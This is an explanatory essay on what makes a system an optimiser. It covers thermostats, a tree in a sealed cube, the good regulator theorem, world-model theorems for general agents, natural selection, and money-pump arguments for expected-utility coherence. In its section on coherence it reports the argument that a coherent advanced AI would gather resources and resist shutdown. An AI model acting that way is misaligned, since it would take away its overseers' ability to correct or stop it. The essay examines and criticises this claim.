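
The thermostat's score depends heavily on the choice of default. Suppose the target is a temperature within one degree of 20 °C and the thermostat achieves it. If the default is a boiler that is always off, the room would have cooled to 0 °C, so the target had zero probability and Yudkowsky's formula gives infinitely many bits. If the default is a boiler that goes on or off at random every ten minutes, the room would have been within a degree of 20 °C about a quarter of the time, which gives 2 bits. If the default is a boiler fixed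 at half power, the room would have stayed at exactly 20 °C, so the thermostat scores 0 bits.

A boiler at half power does this well in only one kind of weather. If the temperature outdoors drops to −5 °C, the room will settle at 15 °C, whereas the thermostat will run the boiler for longer and keep the room near 20 °C. Forty minutes after someone shuts the open window, the room with the boiler at half power is still at only 15.8 °C. The thermostat's advantage appears only when we consider weather and accidents that may never happen, and to score it we have to assign each of them a probability. A plant has no dial, so the observer must also infer its target. Demski suggests that someone might find a measure of "control power" that rates bottle caps very low and feedback loops high, but doesn't propose one.

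### Kinds of system or kinds of analysis

Demski tries several ways to make the distinction precise, and none of them quite works. One proposal is that selection gets perfect feedback on each option. But the usual method of training neural networks is a form of selection that works with noisy estimates, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller.

Another idea is that a controller's choices affect its later options. This fails for a gambler facing a row of slot machines with fixed but unknown odds. The machines are the same after every pull, yet Demski regards this as a control problem because the gambler keeps the winnings and losses from every pull. This suggests a third version of the distinction, in which only the end result matters in selection, while every outcome along the way matters in control. Demski likes this version best, but it seems to misclassify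 natural selection as control.

Each process can also be part of the other. Engineers often find a good controller by searching, for instance by training a neural network in a simulator to steer a robot. A good search algorithm also has to choose which candidate to test next. Each test takes time that the algorithm can't get back, so choosing the next candidate is a control problem.

Demski comes to suspect that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. Even a search algorithm, seen from outside, gives one answer that does well or badly in the world, and a control problem, seen from inside, can be solved by comparing possible policies. A chess program can be analysed either way. If this is right, it is a mistake to rank systems by whether they are selectors or controllers. But we can still look inside a particular device to see whether it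 generates and compares candidates, and the thermostat above does not, however we analyse it.

### A tree with no optimising part

Flint's main example of optimisation without an optimiser is a tree in a sealed cube of soil and air, 100 metres on each side. Almost all possible arrangements of the atoms in the cube would be a uniform gas. But from any arrangement that includes a living tree, or even a seed, the contents tend towards one with a fully grown tree. Losing leaves or a branch changes the tree's final shape but doesn't stop it from reaching its full size. According to *The ground of optimization*, the tree would grow a new trunk even if someone cut it down at the base.

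It is hard to say which part of the tree does the optimising. Natural selection explains why such seeds exist, but it is not part of the cube and does not drive this tree's growth. DNA is a more plausible answer, since it stays the same throughout the tree's life and tiny changes to it can be fatal. Flint replies that a strand of DNA can do nothing without the rest of the cell, and that every cell has its own copy, so damage to a few copies makes little difference. The first objection is weaker, because a robot's code can do nothing without the robot either. We can still separate the robot from the ball it moves, but not the tree from what it builds, because the tree builds itself.

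The tree in its cube and the room with its thermostat are both optimising systems by Flint's definition. Each returns to a small set of states after a wide range of disturbances, though some, such as a window that stays open, can prevent this. Neither is an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because the thermostat explicitly represents a target but never generates alternatives, and the tree does not seem to do either. Yudkowsky's usage has also moved towards search. The LessWrong wiki entry *Optimization*, which he edited in May 2026, would exclude both systems because it describes an optimisation process as one that searches for actions and plans that it predicts will hit an improbable target.

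Thermostats and trees differ in how easily someone can give them a new target. You can change a thermostat's target by turning a dial, but giving a tree leaves of a different shape would mean changing the DNA in all its cells at once. A system therefore needs almost no intelligence to have a separate component that holds its objective, and it can steer very well without one.

If we say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 °C, we can predict the temperature without knowing the weather. The rule about the boiler lets us predict this too, and also that if someone holds a candle near the sensor, the boiler will stay off and the room will get cold. Nobody has such a short mechanical rule for a tree. The most useful short description of a tree is that it tends to grow back to full size, which doesn't attribute any wants to it.

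### Does the room regulate the thermostat?

Glanville (1982) argues in *Inside every white box there are two black boxes* that which part of a loop counts as the controller "depends on a point of view". The thermostat seems to be the obvious controller of the room because it switches the heating. But the temperature also switches the thermostat, and the heating partly determines the temperature.

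This is right about causes, since each part does affect the other. But the loop holds some things steady and not others. If the temperature outside falls from 0 to −10 °C, the boiler has to run about three quarters of the time instead of half. The room's temperature hardly changes while the switch's behaviour changes a lot, so the room is not keeping the switch in any particular pattern. And if someone turns the dial down to 15 °C, the room cools to match, but nothing in the room pushes the dial back up to 20. Disturbing the loop can therefore show what its target is and where it is set, but not that the thermostat regulates alone. Flint would agree with Glanville about that last point.

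### The good regulator theorem

A thermostat has nothing it could search. But if good control always required a model of the thing controlled, every good controller would at least have a model it could search. Conant and Ashby set out to prove that good control does require such a model, and their paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*.

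In their set-up, a system is in some state S, a regulator produces an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. A regulator is best if the outcomes vary as little as possible. Conant and Ashby measure this by entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and 1 bit if two outcomes are equally likely. The theorem is that the simplest regulator that achieves the lowest possible outcome entropy always responds to the same state with the same action. Its action R is therefore a function of the state S, written R = h(S).

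To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes brings about one outcome and sometimes another. It could then lower the entropy by shifting some probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall. For instance, a change from 50:50 to 60:40 lowers it from 1 bit to 0.97. A regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy must therefore produce only one outcome in each state. It might still alternate between several actions that lead to that outcome, but this is needless complication, so the simplest regulator uses only one in each state.

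Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system because its actions are a function of the system's states. This is a very weak sense of "model". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the function can be constant, so that the regulator does the same thing in every state. For example, a boiler jammed on at full power would hold the room above it at 40 °C in steady weather. The temperature would have zero entropy, so the boiler would count as a perfect regulator and a model of the room.

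Conant and Ashby were aware of some of these difficulties. They accepted that a needlessly complicated regulator could be just as good without being a model. They also admitted that "model" can be defined in so many ways that one might make almost any claim true "simply by adjusting the definitions", though they considered their own definition natural. Even so, they concluded that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that their theorem and a similar principle from control engineering are no evidence for this, because the definitions of a model that both use also cover systems that do not use one.

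Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. If the regulator must work from other data that determine the state, the theorem still holds, but it shows only that the regulator behaves as if it first worked out the state, not that it actually does so. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, keep the general idea but make the model part of an observer's interpretation, arguing that an observer can interpret any system that regulates successfully as having a model.

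### When control does require information

Some results do put requirements on the controller itself. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* explains a theorem of Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd about how much a controller can reduce entropy in one step. A "blind" controller acts without any information about the current state, like the boiler fixed at half power. The theorem states that

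entropy reduction ≤ the most that any blind controller could achieve + I(X; A)

where I(X; A) is the mutual information between the state X and the action A, meaning the number of bits that one reveals about the other. Ear plugs are blind, and they reduce noise fairly well. Noise-cancelling headphones do better because they listen to the incoming sound and produce its inverse.

In a more exact example, a computer secretly picks a string of five binary digits and a player submits a guess. If the guess is right, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs its own string. The player tries to make the output as predictable as possible. The best blind guess leaves 4.94 bits of entropy. If the player sees one digit first, the entropy can be cut to 4.85 bits, and if the player sees all five, it can be cut to zero. But having information about something falls short of having a model of it.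 A thermostat's choice between on and off carries at most one bit about the temperature, which is enough for its job.

Wentworth gives conditions under which a controller must store something more like a real model, equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the system's possible states. The controller must make the best possible decisions while storing as little information as possible. It receives information before it learns which of many tasks it faces, and must keep some of that information until then. For example, someone might inspect a house in the morning and hear only in the afternoon whether to heat it, sell it or rewire it. The tasks must also be varied enough that any difference in what the controller should believe would change the best choice in at least one of them. A thermostat has the same task every time and doesn't need to remember anything.

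### What general agents must contain

Richens and colleagues also start from a variety of tasks, but they don't assume perfect decisions or limited storage. Their environment has a finite number of states, at least two possible actions and fixed probabilities of moving between states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state exactly and never chooses at random. It can pursue any goal of at most n steps, including either-or goals such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer. Its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A world model, in their sense, gives the approximate probability of each next state for every state and action.

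They prove that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out a world model. For example, a robot might face a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. An experimenter gives it a goal it can meet in two ways. It can turn left and then get at most k openings in 20 pushes, or turn right and then get more than k. An ideal robot chooses the more likely alternative. The chance of at most 5 openings is 42% and of at most 6 is 61%, so it turns right for every k up to 5 and left from 6 onwards. From this switch, the experimenter can conclude that the door opens about 6 times in 20.

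If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, an agent that can handle goals of 101 steps reveals the probability to within 0.075. With 1,001 steps, the error is at most 0.024. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average.

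A second theorem gives an important exception. An agent that only has to achieve goals at the next step doesn't need a world model, because its choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities. The thermostat fits this exception fairly well, and in any case it has only one kind of goal. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, finds the same exception while weakening the other assumptions. The agent needs only a low average failure rate across the test goals, and it can choose partly at random.

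These results apply quite directly to a broadly intelligent system, meaning one that can do many kinds of task. Such a system probably has to contain a good deal of information about how its environment works. The theorem does not carry over exactly, because some changes in real environments are irreversible. For example, an agent that breaks a vase can't make it whole again.

### A model without a search

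An agent can have a world model without searching it. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A huge table that listed the right action for every goal and history would satisfy their theorem. An experimenter could recover the probabilities from it, but the agent would only look up entries. *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* makes a related distinction between behaviour guided by predictions and behaviour that some process has selected because it works. The table's entries could have been selected in this second way.

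*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives a stranger example. It extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't fully see their surroundings. In the proof, an optimal agent makes one informed choice between the two alternatives and then moves entirely at random. This works because a random walk eventually makes all the required attempts and there is no penalty for taking a long time. The agent needs the right probabilities for its first move, but it doesn't need to search for a route, and it can achieve its goal without knowing it. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if delay were penalised.

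The table is impractical because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with n. A real system with limited memory would have to compute most of its answers. It could do this by searching a model, but it could also use a formula, as guided missiles may do, or a function learned during training.

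## Evolution by natural selection

Natural selection is the standard example of an optimiser without a mind. It produced the seeds of a tree and the nerves that warm a cow before its blood cools, though nobody designed them. According to *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution* (Thomas, Hamant and colleagues, 2026), natural selection occurs when inherited differences between individuals cause systematic differences in how successfully they reproduce.

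### Designs that chance would almost never produce

The case for calling evolution an optimiser rests on products such as eyes and wings, which chance would almost never produce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, the best explanation for such things before Darwin was that somebody had designed them.

A stretch of DNA 50 letters long might work best with one exact sequence. Each letter has four possible values, so a random sequence would match it about once in 10³⁰ tries. Reaching it counts as 100 bits of optimisation by Yudkowsky's measure, if the default is a population with the same mutations where the sequence doesn't affect reproduction.

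Selection can reach the sequence because improvements accumulate. If each correct letter gives its carriers 1% more offspring, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1% per generation. A correct letter then takes about 1,400 generations to spread from one individual in 10,000 to 99% of the population. A random sequence has about 38 wrong letters, so correcting them one after another would take roughly 50,000 generations, plus the wait for the right mutations. Real genes are harder to improve this way, because many changes help only in combination with others.

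Much of natural selection's effectiveness comes from inheritance. Thomas and colleagues also discuss systems, such as minerals, in which stable arrangements become more common simply because they last longer. If nothing carries over from one arrangement to the next, each good arrangement has to arise all at once, which for the DNA sequence would take about 10³⁰ attempts.

### Fisher's theorem

A score in bits needs a target, and the obvious candidate is fitness, roughly the number of offspring that an individual leaves. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. For a population with separate generations, it states that

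partial change in average fitness = additive genetic variance in fitness / average fitness

The additive genetic variance is the variance of the fitness we predict for individuals by giving each gene variant a fixed value and adding up the values of each individual's variants. We choose the values that make these predictions fit the data best. In asexual organisms that copy themselves exactly, the additive genetic variance includes all the inherited variation. Suppose half of such a population leave 1.1 offspring each and the other half leave 0.9. The average is 1 and the variance is 0.01. In the next generation, 55% belong to the fitter type, so the average rises to 1.01, as the theorem predicts.

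As Birch explains in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Fisher's theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness that would have occurred if every gene variant's average effect on fitness had stayed the same. Since a variance is never negative, this part never lowers average fitness. Average fitness can still fall, because these effects often change as genes become more or less common. Sewall Wright, another founder of population genetics, pictured evolution as a population climbing a landscape whose height is its average fitness. He took Fisher's theorem to support this picture, but Fisher strongly disagreed.

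Geneticists took decades to accept this reading. Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, compares two editions of a standard textbook by Warren Ewens. In the 1979 edition, Ewens interprets the theorem to mean that average fitness never decreases, and calls it false. In the 2004 edition, he accepts the theorem and rejects only the old interpretation. Grafen (2002), in *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program*, says that the correct version does not guarantee that any single trait will increase for more than one generation, because the effects of genes can change every generation.

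### How selection can lower average fitness

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the payoffs are numbers of offspring, offspring copy their parent's strategy, and individuals in a large population meet at random.

| Share of defectors | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per defector | Average |
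|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | – | 3 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| 100% | – | 1 | 1 |

Defectors leave more offspring than cooperators in any mixture of the two, so their share grows. If they start as 1% of the population, they exceed 99% after 13 generations. Selection is the only force at work, and over the same period it lowers the average from 2.99 to 1.01.

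Fisher's theorem is still true here. When 10% of the population are defectors, the variance in fitness is about 0.325, and dividing it by the average fitness of 2.89 gives 0.11. In the next generation, 15.9% are defectors. If cooperators still left 2.7 offspring and defectors 4.6, the average would now be 3.00, an increase of 0.11. But both types now meet more defectors and leave fewer offspring, so the average falls to 2.82.

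The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha suggested that the theorem describes what selection does in a constant environment. On this reading, selection raised average fitness, but a worsening environment lowered it by more. Birch objects that selection often changes this "environment" itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, the environment gets worse because selection makes defectors more common. Knowing what selection would do in a constant environment therefore tells us very little about this population.

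Average fitness can also fall when no individual's success depends on how others behave. In sexual species, offspring receive new combinations of genes, so a variant that helped a parent may harm its offspring. Birch cites Patrick Moran's 1964 model of two interacting genes, in which average fitness decreases over time.

### Genetic drift

Some individuals leave more offspring because they are lucky, for instance because lightning struck a competitor. Their genes then become more common whether or not they are any better. Biologists call this genetic drift. According to *Fruit of Preterition*, a blog post about natural selection and agency, selection can reliably distinguish a mutation that multiplies fitness by 1 + s only if

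|s| × Nₑ ≥ 1

where Nₑ is the effective population size, meaning the size of an idealised population with the same amount of random variation. In a population of 10,000, the smallest difference that selection can detect is about 1 in 10,000. A mutation that gives its carriers one extra offspring per hundred is far above this threshold. If it gives them one extra per million, its fate is almost entirely a matter of luck.

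Suppose that half of the 10,000 individuals carry a variant. Chance typically moves this share by about half a percentage point per generation, while an advantage of 1 in 10,000 moves it by only 0.0025 percentage points. Selection moves the share in the same direction every generation, whereas random changes partly cancel out, so the total effect of selection would match that of chance after about 40,000 generations. By then, chance alone would probably have eliminated one of the variants. With an advantage of 1 in 1,000, selection would match chance after about 400 generations.

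Most beneficial mutations also disappear. A new mutation with a 1% advantage starts in a single individual, which may die young, and in the standard model it has only about a 2% chance of spreading to the whole population. But a mutation with no effect has a 1 in 10,000 chance, so the advantage makes this outcome about 200 times as likely.

Luck that affects a whole group at once makes it harder to say what selection maximises. *Fruit of Preterition* imagines a tribe living in gardens, where its numbers usually grow tenfold each generation but there is a 1% chance per generation that everyone dies. Another tribe lives on a heath, where its numbers always grow by 10%. Expected growth is far higher in the gardens, yet the garden tribe has only a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 generations. It does better than the heath tribe over a few generations but worse over many. A claim that selection maximises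 the expected number of descendants therefore needs to specify a period.

### The debate over maximisation

Biologists who study animal behaviour commonly assume that organisms act as if they were trying to maximise their fitness. Many population geneticists think that theory does not support this assumption. Alan Grafen defends it by arguing that the geneticists have refuted a different claim, about the average fitness of a population. A biologist who calls an eye well designed is comparing it with other eyes that the same animal might have had, so Grafen considers examples in which average fitness falls irrelevant.

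The prisoner's dilemma shows why this is a strong reply. When everyone defects, average fitness is as low as it can be, but each defector gets a payoff of 1 and would get 0 by cooperating, so each is doing as well as it can given what the others do. Okasha and Paternotte (2014) criticise Grafen on other points in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, but they agree that maximisation by individuals and maximisation by populations are separate topics.

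Grafen wants to prove a connection between changes in gene frequency and good design. He represents genetic change with the Price equation, which in its simplest form equates the change in a gene's frequency with the covariance between carrying the gene and relative reproductive success. He then defines a set of feasible body plans or behaviours and assigns each a fitness. He proves that if every individual has the best feasible design, no gene should change in frequency and no feasible alternative would spread. All individuals then have equal success, so no gene can covary with it.

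The converse also holds, provided that "no gene" includes imaginary genes assigned to individuals in any way we like. If none of these covaries with success, everyone must be equally successful, and if no alternative design would spread either, everyone must have the best design. The proofs assume that there is no mutation, inheritance is fair and all individuals face the same problems. The 2002 and 2008 versions also exclude cases where one individual's success depends on what others do, so they don't cover the prisoner's dilemma. Grafen's separate 2006 version covers social behaviour by using inclusive fitness, which also counts an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction.

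Birch's main objection is that Grafen's conditions do not describe a stable population. Suppose that people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene, who have some protection from malaria, have a fitness of 1. People with no copies have a fitness of 0.9, and people with two copies, who have sickle-cell anaemia, have a fitness of 0.2. The gene frequencies stop changing when one in nine copies of the gene is the sickle-cell variant, even though about 80% of people then have a less than optimal genotype.

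Now suppose that everybody has exactly one copy. They all have the best constitution, which satisfies Grafen's conditions. But if they mate at random, a quarter of their children will have no copy and another quarter will have two. So neither stability nor optimality in a population guarantees the other. Grafen himself points out such cases, but describes them as exceptional.

Selection may also never reach a stable endpoint. Male side-blotched lizards come in three types, distinguished by throat colour. Orange males take territory from blue ones, blue males guard their mates against yellow ones, and yellow males sneak past orange ones to mate. When one type becomes common, the type that beats it spreads, so the population cycles through the three. Each type has an advantage over the one it replaces, but the lizards do not become better overall.

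The most damaging criticism is probably Okasha and Paternotte's. Grafen's theorems would remain true in a world where genetic and developmental obstacles prevented good design almost everywhere, so the theorems cannot explain why biologists should expect organisms in our world to be well designed. If research that assumes maximisation makes successful predictions, that success, rather than the theorems, justifies the assumption.

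Peter Hammerstein's "streetcar theory" describes how a population could overcome the genetic obstacles. A population may stop for a while at a poor arrangement, as a streetcar does on its route, but new mutations can eventually get it moving again. At the final stop, no individual could do better by being the only one to change its behaviour. Birch replies that a population will get there only if the environment stays the same for long enough and the genes are flexible enough, and that mathematics cannot guarantee these conditions.

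In *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, Gardner (2019) defends using maximisation without claiming that evolution reaches a maximum. Biologists can calculate the best design, derive a prediction from it and test that prediction while accepting that no real trait is perfect. In Gardner's view, Fisher's theorem matters because it identifies the individual organism as the thing with a goal and fitness as the goal. For species in which relatives interact, the goal becomes inclusive fitness.

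Gardner's argument supports a method rather than a law of nature, and it is compatible with the critics' main point that there is no general proof that selection maximises fitness. Birch similarly proposes that when a trait seems close to optimal, biologists can ask which special conditions in its history made this possible, and then look for evidence of them.

### An optimiser but not an agent

Whether evolution hits a small target depends on which target an observer names. In the prisoner's dilemma population that starts with 1% defectors, if the default is drift alone, one type would eventually take over by luck, with a 1% chance that it would be the defectors. Selection then scores 6.6 bits if the preference ordering ranks populations by their share of defectors, but 0 if it ranks them by average fitness, because by that ranking selection has produced the worst possible outcome.

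Flint's definition gives a clearer answer for this population, which counts as an optimising system because the defectors take over again if someone adds many cooperators. The lizard population doesn't settle into a single state, so it counts only if we treat the whole cycle as the target.

The internal-search definition is harder to apply to evolution. Populations generate new variants, and the more successful ones become more common directly through births and deaths. But nothing in nature represents fitness as an objective and uses it to score organisms. On a strict reading of the definition, evolution is therefore not an optimiser, although Hubinger and colleagues explicitly say that it is.

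One could relax the definition and require only that someone can easily work out the objective from the mechanism. This seems reasonable, since gradient descent can also run without calculating the score it improves. The best kind of lizard depends on which lizards are already there, but that doesn't show that evolution lacks a fixed objective. When a chess program learns by playing itself, its best moves also change as its opponent improves, though its objective is always checkmate. The more important difference is that the program contains a definition of checkmate, which a programmer can edit. Evolution has no stored objective to edit, although a pigeon breeder can decide which birds reproduce.

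Demski classifies evolution as selection rather than control because it tries out many candidates. One critic answered that evolution has most of the features of a controller, since its feedback is poor, each step depends on the last, and most possible organisms are out of reach. It also works on real organisms instead of a model, and it never stops to give a final result. The critic accepted that evolution tests many variants in parallel. Both descriptions seem right, but at different scales. Evolution resembles selection within a generation, when many variants compete, and control across generations, because a population follows a single path and cannot return to an earlier point.

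Others conclude that evolution is an optimiser but not an agent. It is spread over countless organisms, and no boundary like a person's body separates it from its surroundings. It also doesn't act on predictions. *Optimisation* contrasts bacteria that develop resistance to an antibiotic with a hacker who finds a way into a secure system. Both get past a defence, but only the hacker can plan how to do it. Resistance spreads because the bacteria that happen to have it survive and multiply.

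Describing evolution as steering can still be useful. A doctor who expects a virus to "find" a way around a new drug can predict resistance without knowing which mutation will cause it. But the description can also mislead people into thinking that evolution works for the good of the population, which the prisoner's dilemma shows is not always true.

According to Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha accepts talk of goals more readily for organisms than for selection itself. We can treat a cactus as an agent that wants to survive and its spines as a means to that end, even though organisms mostly carry out evolved habits rather than pursue fitness. Okasha allows this treatment only if the organism's traits evolved to serve a single purpose.

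Some flowering plants fail this condition because genes in their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, stop them from producing pollen. These genes pass to the next generation through seeds but not pollen, so they can benefit from a change that prevents the plant from fathering offspring. Male sterility makes sense as a goal of the mitochondrial genes but not of the plant. Wilson replies that unity of purpose comes in degrees, and that people remain agents when their own aims conflict.

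## The agent that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

A flowering plant whose genes work against one another has no single goal. At the opposite extreme, decision theorists study an agent whose preferences are consistent enough to be described by assigning one number to each outcome. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out the conditions for this in the 1940s, and a popular argument that intelligent systems must be optimisers starts from their theorem.

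### Four axioms and a theorem

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, and getting something for certain counts as a lottery with one outcome. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, states four axioms, which in plain words are:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
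- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, as long as it gets the same thing, Z, the rest of the time.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

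An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can give every outcome a utility u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

expected utility = Σ (probability of outcome × u(outcome))

Suppose someone prefers a concert to a film and a film to an evening at home. We can give the concert a utility of 1 and the evening at home a utility of 0. If they are indifferent between the film and a lottery with a 70% chance of the concert and a 30% chance of the evening at home, the film has a utility of 0.7. A coin toss between the concert and the evening at home has an expected utility of 0.5, so they would prefer the film. We can use these three utilities to predict their choice between any two lotteries over the three evenings.

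Their choices do not determine the 0 and the 1, however. If we multiply every utility by 100 and add 20, the concert becomes 120, the film 90 and the evening at home 20. The coin toss is now worth 70, which is still less than the film. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise differ in their zero points and the size of their degrees. On both utility scales, the film is 70% of the way from home to the concert, and only ratios of differences like this have any meaning.

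An agent that looks up every choice in a table can satisfy the axioms, so they don't require an agent to calculate expected utilities, or to search at all. They also take the probabilities as given, so they don't specify what an agent should regard as depending on its choice.

### The dean's three contracts

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends the axioms by arguing that people who violate them can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. In his opening story, set in 1955, a dean has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because it pays much more. They prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, because it is more prestigious for slightly less money, and they prefer the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each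 change of contract.

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full, $5,000 | Assistant, $6,000 | $20 |
| 2 | Assistant, $6,000 | Associate, $5,500 | $40 |
| 3 | Associate, $5,500 | Full, $5,000 | $60 |

The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

A candidate who knew about all three offers in advance could avoid this by reasoning backwards. They would certainly accept the third trade, so accepting the second would leave them with the full professorship and $60 less. They prefer to stop at the assistant professorship, having paid $20 for a contract they like better than their original one, which is not a sure loss.

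Gustafsson responds by changing the order of the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to let the candidate keep the full professorship and end the meeting. If they refuse, he will offer to swap it for the associate professorship for free, and if they refuse that too, for the assistant professorship. A candidate who refuses all three offers keeps the full professorship without paying. But the candidate knows that they would accept the last offer, so the second offer is in effect a choice between associate and assistant, and they would choose associate. Refusing to pay therefore means becoming an associate professor, and they would rather pay $20 to remain a full professor. In a longer version of this pump, the candidate loses more than $1,000,000.

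### From coherence to optimisation

AI safety researchers often call preferences that satisfy the axioms coherent. Thornley reconstructs the argument from coherence as follows. An agent that we cannot represent as maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in no such way. A sufficiently advanced agent will not follow dominated strategies, so we can represent it as maximising expected utility. People who use the argument typically add that such an agent will pursue goals, gather resources and resist being shut down, which would make it an optimiser.

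Thornley, who traces the argument to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, rejects its starting point. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about losses. Dutch book arguments show that some agents will accept bets that together guarantee a loss, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are already complete and transitive. Money pumps remain, but they are arguments with debatable assumptions, not theorems. Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms all assume completeness, so the case for those axioms depends heavily on whether a capable agent's preferences must be complete.

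### The egg and the album

Thornley gives the example of someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg, just as adding a dollar to one of two identical pots of money would make them prefer that pot. But they may still have no preference between the album and the egg with the dollar. In that case they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which violates completeness.

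A trader might exploit the gap. The person has the egg and a dollar and swaps both for the album, since they don't prefer what they have. They then swap the album for the egg alone, since they have no preference between those two either. They have now lost a dollar. Unlike the candidate in the dean's office, though, they could have refused either trade without going against their preferences.

Thornley therefore suggests a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. The person has given up the egg and the dollar, so they will not accept the egg alone and will keep the album. If they know which offers are coming, can reason backwards and have transitive strict preferences, this policy protects them from every money pump for completeness and never makes them act against a preference. A simpler rule, to accept only definite improvements, does not work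 as well, because someone who starts with the egg alone would refuse to swap it for the album even if they could then swap the album for the egg and a dollar.

Gustafsson had already argued against policies of this kind. By the time of the second swap, the egg with the dollar is no longer available, so the agent's earlier refusal of it is a sunk cost. In his view, a choice should depend only on the remaining options. He concludes that the first swap was irrational, whatever happens afterwards.

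This is a reasonable position about what rationality requires, but the argument from coherence depends on a prediction about what capable agents will do. An agent that remembers its past offers doesn't lose the dollar, whether or not its reasons are good ones. A better reply is that the policy gradually fills the gaps in the person's preferences. After the first swap, the person acts as if they preferred the album to the egg alone, and an observer could fit a utility function to their later choices if those were all the observer saw. But this apparent preference came from the order of the offers, and a different order could have reversed it.

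One could also try to construct a coherence theorem by using the dean's pump to rule out cycles and then applying the complete class theorem. This fails because preferences without cycles can still be incomplete, like those of the person with the egg and the album.

### Would a capable agent repair its preferences?

Gustafsson holds that rationality shouldn't depend on luck, so a possible money pump is enough for his argument, even if nobody is likely to meet such a dean. The likelihood matters a great deal, however, for predicting how real agents will behave.

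AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists the conditions under which the threat of losses makes an agent more coherent. The agent must be able to detect the problem, which may be hard if it involves a logical relation among all its preferences. The likely losses must be large enough to deserve attention. The agent must respond by becoming coherent, instead of concluding that losing money is good because each trade was good. It must also be able to change its own preferences. People violate the axioms in experiments, yet most of them don't lose their savings. An agent might also find it easier to stop trading with whoever is exploiting it than to revise all its preferences. AI Impacts concludes that some pressure towards coherence exists but may often be too weak to matter.

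### The twitching robot

Even a perfectly coherent agent may have nothing that we would recognise as a goal. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function, if utility can depend on the whole history of the world. The function is:

u(history, action) = 1 if the agent would in fact take that action after that history, and 0 otherwise

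The agent earns 1 at every step, and no other behaviour can earn more. One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. If it twitches left, right and left again, it has maximised the utility function that rewards exactly those movements. By Yudkowsky's measure, with random twitches as the default, it scores 3 bits, and after 100 twitches it would score 100. The score means nothing, because we chose the target after seeing the result. We also can't predict anything from Shah's function until we know what the robot will do, whereas we can use the three utilities for the concert, the film and the evening at home to predict choices we have not yet seen.

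Defenders of the argument reply that utility should depend only on states of the world at particular times. This does rule out some behaviour. If a robot walks from room A to B to C and back to A, no utility function over rooms can make every move an improvement. But Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI's preferences take this form, and some things worth caring about, such as whether someone has kept a promise, depend on what happened earlier.

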